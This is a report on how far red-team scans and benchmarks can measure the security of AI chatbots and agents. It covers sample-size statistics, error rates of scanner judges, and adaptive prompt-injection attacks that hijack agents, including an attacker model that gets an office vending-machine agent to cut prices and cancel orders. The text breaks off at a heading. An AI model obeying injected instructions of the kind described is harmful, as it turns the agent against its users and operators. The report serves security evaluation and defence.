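If a scan of 300 prompts finds no successful attacks, the statistical rule of three gives an approximate upper limit of 1% for the true success rate, which is 3 divided by the number of prompts. If the true rate were 1% or more, less than 5% of such scans would find nothing. Lower rates are harder to rule out. At a true rate of 0.1%, about 74% of scans this size would find nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs nearly 3,000 prompts to bring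 this figure below 5%.

An upper limit of 1% on the success rate applies to each try. If the true rate were 1% for every goal, an attacker with 392 tries would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit also depends on how well the judge detects successes. If the judge missed half of them, the limit would rise to about 2%.

The 300 tries also have to be independent, and scanners often write many prompts from one template. A target that resists one version will probably resist the others, so each extra version adds less information. Kaur gives a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ (rho) measures how closely their results agree. With 30 templates, ten prompts from each and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%. If all ten prompts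 from a template always gave the same result, the scan would count as 30 tries, with a limit of about 9.5%. Kaur also warns against counting the messages in an adaptive attack separately, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

Even if the attacks are perfectly independent, the limit applies only to attacks from the same source as the ones in the scan. Suppose a scanner sends 300 attacks through a recruitment assistant's chat window and all of them fail. The assistant might still obey every instruction hidden in a CV. Because the scan included no CVs, the success rate for that kind of attack could be anything from 0% to 100%. A million more failed attacks through the chat window would lower the limit there but still wouldn't test the CVs.

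Kaur states this point in general terms. The target could fail on a group of attacks that the scanner almost never produces and a real attacker uses nearly all the time. To apply the scan's limit to real attacks, the tester needs some further reason to think that the attacker's mix of attacks is similar to the scanner's. ExecutiveGov reports that a 2026 NIST publication makes a related distinction for benchmarks, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across a wider population of similar questions. A real attacker may go outside even that wider population.

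Testers have little evidence about how similar the two sources are. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found clear differences. But even a good collection of attacks should differ from these messages, because most came from ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of messages from real attackers and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

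### The average and the worst case

An average attack success rate describes what happens when someone picks attacks at random, but real attackers pick the ones they expect to work. If a target blocks 999 attacks every time and fails against one other 90% of the time, the average attack success rate is 0.09%. An attacker who knows about that one attack succeeds 90% of the time, and can sell or publish it for others to use.

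Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put this distinction into mathematical form. They give each prompt i its own probability p_i of producing a harmful reply. The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities. The aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful reply when each of n prompts is sent once, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

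The paper also gives a way to estimate both risks from a small test. It uses the ten most dangerous prompts in the test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. When 900 prompts were used to make predictions about 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is impressive, and more useful than an average to a company expecting millions of messages. But the method assumes that the test and the real messages come from the same source, so it could not have used tests in the chat window to predict the attack hidden in a CV. The misuse forecasts also cover only attackers who do not adapt.

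Some security experts reject averages almost entirely. The programmer Willison, in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, writes that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will find the 1% that works. This is a good rule for systems that attackers can probe easily and repeatedly. It is less convincing for the applicant with one CV and no feedback, whose chance of success would be about 1 in 100. Even then, someone who sent the same CV to a thousand companies using that system could expect about ten successes.

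The average also doesn't reflect how much damage each attack would do. Suppose one attack makes an office agent send a harmless email, works half the time and costs the company $10 when it succeeds. Another steals customer files, works 1% of the time and costs $1 million when it succeeds. The average success rate is 25.5%, and blocking the email attack would cut it to 0.5%. But nearly all the expected loss would remain, because each attempt at the email attack costs the company $5 on average, while each attempt to steal the files costs $10,000. CAISI makes the same point about its five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. It advises testers to look at each task separately and to take a severe one seriously even if it rarely succeeds.

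### Uses that do not need an accurate rate

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to a company that only wants to find flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common they are. One confirmed example gives the company a flaw to fix, however many tries the scanner needed and whether or not its prompts resembled those of real attackers.

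Kaur, who works for the security vendor APIsec, also defends the rates, provided that testers state what they can show. Suppose a model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is very weak evidence. A scan of ordinary size can therefore help with common failures but provides little evidence about rare and catastrophic ones.

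A clean result is also more informative if the scanner is good at distinguishing weak targets from strong ones. Kaur suggests running the same procedure on a model with a known weakness. Suppose a full attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable one. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so a vendor that advertises only this number leaves out the rate against acceptable models, which a buyer needs to interpret a pass.

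Fixed tests are also good at detecting change. If a team tests two versions of a chatbot with the same prompts and judge, many of the test's faults affect both results equally. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the expected difference between the reported rates is (TPR − FPR) times the true difference. With the judge from the earlier example, the scanner would on average report 80% of the true change.

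Detecting a small change still requires a large test. Kaur calculates that a team would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%. A team that uses the same prompts on both versions can often learn more by comparing the results for each prompt. If an attack failed a hundred times against the old version and works every time against the new one, something has changed, even if the overall rate has hardly moved.

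However, the new version must not have been trained on the benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues describe testers who rerun a benchmark on a new version of a system, unaware that its developers have added the benchmark to the training data. The prompts and the judge are the same, but a better score may mean only that the model has seen those prompts.

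## Laboratory tests of the scanners themselves

A team can correct an attack success rate for a faulty judge only if it knows how often the judge is wrong, and scanner reports rarely include that error rate. Researchers at Fujitsu have published two studies that estimate it for open-source scanners. They ran the scanners on well-known models and compared the judges' decisions with labels from another source.

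### Four scanners on the same four models

In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four models, using about 5,000 attack prompts. They believe this was the first hands-on comparison of scanners. Giskard comes from a company also called Giskard. CyberSecEval, from Meta, mainly tests whether a model writes insecure or malicious code. Dheekonda and colleagues still listed it among the most widely adopted tools in May 2026.

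The study used garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2. The two projects have since reached 0.18 and 1.0, so the error rates do not describe the current tools. The results still indicate roughly how much scanners can differ on the same model. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each scanner reported as successful.

| Scanner | Command-R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
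| PyRIT | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

On GPT-4o, garak reported a rate six times as high as PyRIT's. Judging errors cannot explain the whole gap. Brokman and colleagues put the judges' margin of error at about 17 points for garak and 9 for PyRIT, so garak's rate would still have been at least 38% and PyRIT's at most 18%. Most of the remaining difference probably came from the attacks. The researchers had to assemble some of the PyRIT and Giskard attacks themselves, following the makers' instructions, so another team might have got different rates from the same tools.

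The scanners agreed more closely on which models were weakest. Command-R had the highest rate of successful attacks in three of the four scanners, and Llama 3 had the lowest in three. But a company that used only PyRIT would have thought Command-R about as safe as Llama 3, even though garak's jailbreaks worked on Command-R nearly three times in four.

Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 responses by hand to check the judges. They left out any response that was not clearly a success or a failure. Judges probably make more mistakes on unclear responses, so their true error rates may have been higher than those measured.

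The worst result was for garak's "context and continuation" attacks on Command-R, where garak reported a success rate of 23% with a margin of error of 26 points. Brokman and colleagues equate this with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT's judges, which are language models, had the lowest error rates overall.

The researchers based the 37% figure on 90 prompts they labelled out of the category's 2,852, and all 90 came from two kinds of attack called Goodside and Misleading. If garak's judges did better on the other attacks, 37% is too high for the category as a whole.

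Brokman and colleagues say that context and continuation attacks exploit a model's biases about ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and religion. These attacks made up 72% of the garak prompts in their study, so a success rate pooled over all the garak prompts would have depended mostly on offensive language. Offensive language matters, but it has little to do with whether an attacker could steal data or take over an agent's tools.

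The study also gives five examples of judging errors:

- A Giskard judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had used it to say that it was willing to produce unethical content.
- A garak judge was looking for a name followed by a colon, and missed a response that gave the name without one.
- In a multi-turn test, a model judge noticed that half of a response contained the forbidden information. It still recorded a refusal because the other half declined to help.
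- Giskard had a model write safety requirements for the chatbot under test. The model invented a rule that the chatbot must offer users a way to report problems, and the judge then failed the chatbot for an ordinary, correct refusal.
- CyberSecEval passed a response containing harmful code and gave no reason.

Four of these five errors were successful attacks that the judge missed, so a team that reads only the successes in a scanner's report would not find them.

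### Changing only the judge

Scanners differ in both their attacks and their judges, so it is hard to tell from comparing whole scanners how much each contributes. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, kept the attacks and responses fixed and changed only the judge. They ran garak 0.13.2 on Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts from each of 25 attack categories. They ran each scan three times at a temperature of 0, which produced about 23,000 responses. Most of the repeats were probably near copies, so the number of distinct responses is closer to 8,000.

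Garak's default judge for the attack then labelled each response, and so did the language model Grok-4.1, which had a general description of what counts as a successful attack. About 82% of garak's judges follow fixed rules, such as searching for certain words.

Suppose a test asks a chatbot to write that the Moon is made of cheese, and the chatbot replies, "The Moon is made of rock." A keyword judge that searches for phrases such as "I can't" finds none and records a successful attack. A model judge classifies the reply as a correction and records a failed attack. The same good reply is therefore scored differently depending on which judge the scanner uses.

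Erez and colleagues measured how often this happens with a disagreement rate, D:

D = (responses on which the two judges disagree) / (all responses).

D was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It was lowest for Continuation, at 1.3%, and highest for Misleading, at 97%.

To assess which judge was right when they disagreed, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses again in the 22 categories with a D above 5%. GPT-5.2 received the attack's goal, the prompt and the response, but not the other judges' decisions. garak's default judges agreed with its labels 72% of the time, compared with 89% for Grok-4.1, 85% for GPT-4o and 82% for Microsoft's Phi-4. A majority vote of the three models agreed 88% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone.

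The averages hide large differences between categories:

| Category | What the attack tries to get | Default judge | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Support for a false claim | 2% | 94% |
| MalwareGen | Malicious code | 21% | 95% |
| Topic | Engagement with a controversial subject | 51% | 60% |
| TAP | A forbidden answer, through an automated jailbreak | 82% | 75% |
| Leak Replay | Text from the training data | 88% | 79% |
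| ANSI Escape | Control codes for a computer terminal | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | Strings that set off virus or spam filters | 100% | 98% |

The default judge for Misleading was wrong 98% of the time. Such consistent error suggests a simple fault in the tool, such as a bad list of phrases, more than a hard problem of interpretation. The fault may also have affected the 2024 study, because Misleading was one of the two attacks behind the 37% figure.

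Garak's default judges were right 72% of the time on average, but a few categories with very low accuracy pull that figure down. In the median category, they were right about 79% of the time. The average also leaves out the three categories in which the judges nearly always agreed, so accuracy over a full scan was probably somewhat higher.

garak's default judges did better than Grok-4.1 in the last four categories in the table. For three of them, a successful response usually contains an exact string, such as a control code or a missing word from a famous text. A program can check for an exact string more reliably than a language model can. The exception is TAP, and there Phi-4 beat both with 94%, so the choice of model judge matters too.

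No judge scored above 63% in the Topic category. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every judge does badly, the definition of success may be unclear, and that the developers should rewrite or remove the attack. A better judge would not help much if people can't agree on what counts as success.

These errors could have affected published comparisons of models. The garak test of DeepSeek-R1, for example, relied heavily on versions of the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak. Erez and colleagues found that garak's default judges were right on only 66% of responses to this kind of attack. They used different target models, and possibly a different version of garak, so nobody can use that figure to correct the DeepSeek result. But a difference of a few points between two models in that test could easily have come from the judges' errors.

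NVIDIA also relies on garak. Stelling and colleagues quote the company's safety framework, which calls the tool "a highest-priority assessment of models before release".

### How much a score can move

Erez and colleagues report that the choice of judge could shift a category's success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They compared Grok-4.1 with GPT-5.2, so the figure applies to the better kind of judge, not to garak's defaults.

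It is also an upper limit, not a measured change. Suppose two judges disagree on 30 of 100 responses. Their success rates differ by 30 points if one judge calls all 30 successes and the other calls them all failures, but the rates are identical if the disagreements split 15 each way. The researchers used the share of disagreements as the possible shift. By that method, the range for Topic would be about 40 points, since Grok-4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 59.5% of those responses.

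The total can therefore be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. That may be acceptable to someone who wants only the rate, but it doesn't help a developer who has to find and fix the responses that went wrong.

Better judging was cheap. Generating the responses for one scan cost about $15, and having Grok-4.1 judge all the unreliable categories added $5.25. Replacing just the few judges that were lowering accuracy the most raised it from 72% to 82% for an extra 15 cents. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 of the 22 judges replaced, and fell slightly when the researchers replaced the rest. However, a team would first need reference labels to identify which judges to replace.

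### Whether the reference labels are good enough

"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with GPT-5.2, a language model that can be wrong. To check its labels, the first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed four successful ones. Given the sample size, the true agreement rate could be between about 89% and 96%. The sample included about eight responses from each of the 25 categories, which is too few to say how reliable the labels are in any one category.

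A reference that is wrong 7% of the time can change a judge's measured accuracy by at most 7 points. The true accuracy of garak's default judges would then be between 65% and 79%, and that of Grok-4.1 between 82% and 96%. These ranges do not overlap, so the main result holds, though the gap could be as small as 3 points. If the reference were wrong 11% of the time, which the sample doesn't rule out, the ranges would overlap. Even then, Grok-4.1 would be less accurate only if nearly all the errors in the reference favoured it. They might, because two language models may misread the same responses in the same way.

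A second person labelling the same 200 responses would have helped, because GPT-5.2 had the most trouble with the categories where the right answer was least clear.

Both research teams also had a possible commercial interest. Hofman co-wrote both papers, and Fujitsu develops its own scanner, which it announced in December 2024. In Fujitsu's *Next-generation security through AI agent collaboration* (2025), Hofman describes a scanner with more than 7,000 malicious prompts and 25 types of attack, and calls this "industry-leading coverage". On its product page, Fujitsu offers demonstrations to potential customers and gives a total of over 7,700 vulnerabilities. The scanner and filter in the OECD catalogue have the same name and total.

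Fujitsu could benefit if companies come to doubt the free tools. Neither study tested Fujitsu's scanner, so they are not evidence that it judges responses any better. But Brokman and colleagues published their labelled responses for others to check, and they praised garak for the widest range of attacks and the most effective ones. garak's developers also deny that its scores are scientifically valid. The finding that garak's judges make many mistakes is therefore believable, although the exact figures would be more trustworthy if researchers with no scanner to promote repeated the tests.

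### More successful attacks, but not a better defence

Even with a perfect judge, the number of successful attacks would not show how many different weaknesses a scan has found. Vendors advertise thousands of attacks, and a tool that reports more successes can look more thorough. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) used successful attacks to train defences, to test whether larger collections cover more kinds of attack. If they do, a model trained on a larger collection should be harder to fool.

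One test compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a prompt injection works. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that had not appeared in training. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B. They used two training methods: imitation, in which the model learns to copy recorded examples of correct behaviour, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for finishing the user's task without obeying the injected instruction. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

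| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 8 | 6 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but only one of the differences is large. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, calls the test small and tough. The researchers took the 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, choosing ones in which simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates are therefore higher than they would be on randomly selected tasks.

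The two Llama results add little evidence about the effect of collection size, because PISmith's collection for that model was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's (1,783 attacks against 1,671). On Qwen3-4B, where the sizes were very different, the larger collection did much worse with one training method and slightly better with the other.

The largest difference may have a second cause. After reinforcement learning, the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 55% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, compared with 61% for the copy trained on PISmith's. An agent that abandons more tasks is harder to hijack, which may explain some of the RL-Hammer copy's extra security.

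The results are therefore weak evidence that a larger collection makes a defence worse. They are much better evidence that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to what a defender can learn from them. PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, shows that a large collection can be useful. Its attack tool collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and produced the best defence in every setup.

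He and colleagues think PISmith and RL-Hammer did worse because they kept producing similar attacks. Once an attacker model finds a trick that works, it can earn more rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

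PIPETTE instead sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. To compare the tools, the researchers had a language model rate from 0 to 1 how well the techniques in each tool's collection explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2 and PISmith's stopped improving early in training, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. These results fit the repetition explanation, but the researchers did not check the ratings against human judgement and do not claim that repetition was the only cause.

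Others have noticed similar repetition. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest, run with the University of California, Berkeley, in which AI agents attacked and defended 21 scenarios. When Lambda grouped the 1,433 winning attacks, it found that many used the same approach in unrelated applications. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents another attack tool, reports that most earlier prompt injection tools aimed for a high success rate and did not make variety an explicit goal.

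None of this work directly tests a commercial scanner. PISmith and RL-Hammer are research tools, and *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents its tool as a way of testing defences. Scanners that draw on published research, as garak does, may use more varied attacks, but one that relies on a few templates could have the same problem. A buyer would learn more from the number of distinct techniques that succeeded than from the number of successful prompts.

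### Closed commercial products

No independent laboratory appears to have published a test of a closed commercial scanner. The nearest equivalents test defences. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* sets out 32 scenarios for AI security products, and the laboratory says no vendor commissioned the work. The scenarios cover products that filter an AI system's inputs, outputs and retrieved content, so they can't show whether a scanner finds flaws. SecurityBrief UK reports that NSS Labs, another testing company, has called for independent and realistic tests of AI security products in a market where buyers struggle to verify claims.

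Vendors write many of the rankings available to buyers. Ip, co-founder of Confident AI, ranks it first in *Top 6 AI Testing Platforms for All-in-One Evals, Observability, and Red Teaming*. NeuralTrust ranks its own product first in a list of ten.

Academic researchers tend to study tools they can download. *SkillSecurer* (2026), for example, compares scanners for the add-on skills that people install in AI agents but leaves out those whose software was unavailable.

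Giskard (2026) gives another reason for the lack of tests. Testers can run an ordinary application scanner against a database of known vulnerabilities and count how many it detects, but Giskard says this does not work for AI red teaming. No list could contain every wording that might fool a model, but testers can still build applications with known flaws, as the consultant Snoeck did when he left a permission check out of his chatbot, and count how many each scanner finds. Scanning the same applications without the flaws would show how often each scanner raises a false alarm.

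Brokman and colleagues propose a minimum accuracy for judges on each kind of vulnerability. If a scanner's judge falls below it, the vendor should not be allowed to claim that the scanner detects that kind, however many attacks of that kind it sends. Under this rule, garak's vendor could still have claimed that the version Erez and colleagues tested detects virus and spam strings, but not that it detects malicious code.

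The error rates for open tools may not apply to closed ones. A commercial scanner might have a better judge, or employees who check its findings, but it might also contain the same open-source parts. Fujitsu says its scanner combines its own technology with open-source software, and a customer who sees only the final report can't tell which part produced a given result.

A buyer can run a small test during a free trial by asking the vendor for the full responses as well as the scores. If staff label 100 reported successes and 100 reported failures, chosen at random, they can estimate the scanner's error rate in each group to within about ten percentage points. They should check the contract before publishing the results.

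## Experiments with attackers who adapt

Checking a scanner's judgements by hand makes its count more accurate but doesn't strengthen its attacks. To find out how much a stronger attacker could achieve, researchers have retested systems that did well against fixed attacks, this time adapting the attacks to each system.

### A test on a 2024 model

CAISI published one of these tests in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, where agents come across malicious instructions while doing ordinary tasks. The agents ran on the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. This model resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, so a company that tested both versions with those attacks would have seen a large improvement.

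CAISI's staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of tasks from a simulated office and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack hijacked the agent 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest known attack. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and Slack settings, although the team had not developed them there. An attacker who can practise on the right model may therefore not need to know much about the application built on it.

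CAISI's other result, the rise from 57% to 80% over 25 tries, came from repeating the same attacks. A real attacker could benefit from both repeating attacks and adapting them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these percentages are no guide to current models. A real improvement against known attacks gave the model little protection against new ones, and that finding is still relevant.

### Twelve defences

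In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The developers had often tested them with fixed sets of old attacks, or with general attack algorithms that took no account of the defence.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. In some tests, a language model searched for attacks by revising earlier attempts. Other tests used reinforcement learning, calculations on the target model's internal parameters, or human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text in a prompt so that the model pays more attention to it, rose from as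 low as 1% to over 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so a faulty judge cannot explain these results.

One of the 12 was Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google. The table compares two models with and without it. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Model | Filter | Fixed attack | Automated search | Ordinary tasks completed |
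|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 61% |

Model Armor made attacks harder. On GPT-5 Mini, it cut the search's success rate by 19 percentage points and raised the typical number of queries in a successful search from 58 to 76. But the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks, which is a serious drawback for a filter that still let through more than half of the attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a broader defence.

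The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, whether the model had Model Armor, one of six other defences or no defence. The search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the setup. A tool that sent only the fixed attack would have given all eight setups a perfect score, so a buyer could not have told the best from the worst. A scanner with hundreds of templates would probably have found some weaknesses, so this comparison overstates how poorly a good fixed library would perform.

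The results also don't cover systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted data. Nasr and colleagues left these out because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems restrict what the agent can do, so they suit fewer tasks.

### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the automated search attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded against 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each, while at least one participant succeeded against every combination.

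This experiment compared a single run of the search with a crowd of people, so it gives little evidence of how the search compares with a typical attacker. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search might also have done better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

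Individual submissions often failed, despite the 100% figure. When GPT-5 Mini had a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, only 0.2% of submissions worked. A report on that challenge could correctly state either that 0.2% of submissions succeeded or that attackers broke the defence.

### Which attackers have this much help

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources to test whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of the effort required. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day should not count as secure. When the search attacked a filter, it received the confidence score as well as the verdict. The attacker models trained by reinforcement learning received the methods section of the paper describing each defence, and had 32 sessions of five rounds for each case.

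Few real attackers have all these advantages. The job applicant with one CV has almost none of them, and someone who attacks a public chatbot can keep trying only until the operator notices. An attacker is better placed if a company has built its agent from an open model and an open filter, because anyone can download both and practise in private, with access to the confidence scores, for as long as they like.

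Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence, which one patient person could send from an ordinary account. Knowing how the defence worked helped, but less than one might expect. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs the agent a second time without the user's request to check whether it takes the same actions. The search beat it 76% of the time without this information and 95% of the time with full details of the design. Keeping a filter's design secret may therefore give a vendor only limited protection.

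### One round against fifteen

A scanner that sends each attack once gives an attacker no chance to learn. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much this matters by changing the number of rounds while keeping the scenarios and scoring the same. The three researchers work for Lambda and used the 21 scenarios from its contest between AI agents.

In each battle, an attacker model tried to make a defender model do something the scenario forbade, such as reveal a password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds, saw the defender's replies and could change its approach. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Each scenario had its own checks on the defender's output to determine whether the attack had worked. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 battles altogether.

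| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher results for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. In both sets of results, a one-round test would have missed nearly all the failures, and the success rate was still rising when the battles ended.

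The researchers revised the scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a one-round test can miss a lot, but not that it usually misses this much.

The rise after round 1 also doesn't prove that the attackers learned. By the formula for repeated tries, an attack with a 1% chance of success in each round has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 rounds, so repetition alone could account for most of Gemini's 16.8%. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios in which every attacker had 15 tries. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those without that history won none. The sample is small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

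In another experiment on three scenarios, attackers won 57% of battles when the defender started afresh each round and 31% when it remembered the conversation. When the researchers gave the attacker instructions suited to a continuing conversation, its success rate fell further, to 15%. A scanner that makes all its attempts in one conversation may therefore make a chatbot look safer than it would be against someone who keeps starting new conversations.

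Averages over the 21 scenarios hid opposite weaknesses in Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini. In a larger follow-up, attackers got a secret password out of Opus in 30 of 60 battles but out of Gemini in only 3. In a scenario where attackers falsely claimed authority over whether to accept a research paper, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 battles and Opus in none. Adding a paragraph that told the defender to trust its original task over later additions stopped every attack in the research paper scenario but made no difference in the password scenario. A company choosing between the two models would need to know which of these failures would do more harm in its application.

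Jain and colleagues also found that three attacker models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. But the three models together fought three times as many battles, and attacks counted as distinct if their wording was not identical. The number of distinct attacks against each defender equals the number of battles it lost, so this result doesn't show that the three models used different techniques.

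### Replaying attacks that worked

Libraries of fixed attacks rest on the assumption that an attack that worked once will work again. Jain and colleagues tested this by saving the attack sequences from 62 successful battles and replaying each one three times against all three models. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model that had originally lost the battle, but only 12% of the time against the other two.

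Averaging the results for the other two models hides a large imbalance. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A strong model could therefore score very well against a library of attacks collected from weak models, even if it has many weaknesses of its own.

A developer who reruns a successful attack once and sees it fail has only weak evidence that the flaw is fixed. In the replay experiment, only 67% of the attacks succeeded again, even though nobody had fixed anything. A stricter definition of success in that experiment may explain some of the failures.

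### OpenAI's trained attacker

Automated testing can adapt too. The search that beat Model Armor was a program, and so were all the attackers in Lambda's battles. Both relied on existing language models, but some AI companies now use models trained to attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used automated red teaming with reinforcement learning to look for flaws in its browser agent.

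OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents a stronger attacker, which the company announced on 15 July. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defender models. Training rewarded GPT-Red for causing failures, such as successful prompt injections, and rewarded the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. Its training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs for refining a model after its initial training.

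OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of a public prompt injection contest, using GPT-5.1 as the target and scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%. People did better than the program in the test by Nasr and colleagues, who counted a human success if anyone in a large crowd managed it. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it combined the human results or how many tries each side had. The two experiments also used different targets and attackers, so they don't establish whether people or programs are better at prompt injection.

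GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see what the agent did. It then used its attack on the live agent and achieved all three goals, which were to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. A real attacker would have to build the simulation first, but if they did, limiting the number of tries against the live system would offer little protection.

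OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the released version, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI also found that the training did not reduce the model's ordinary abilities, so the improvement did not come from refusing more work.

However, GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red had finished training. The 0.05% shows that GPT-5.6's training worked against that attacker, even in settings the company had held back for testing. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Sol might do much better.

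The result also covers only attacks sent directly to the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, as most attacks on an office agent would. OpenAI ran new rounds of tests on its next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, using its latest internal attackers, and says the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

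### Adaptive tests in Anthropic's system card

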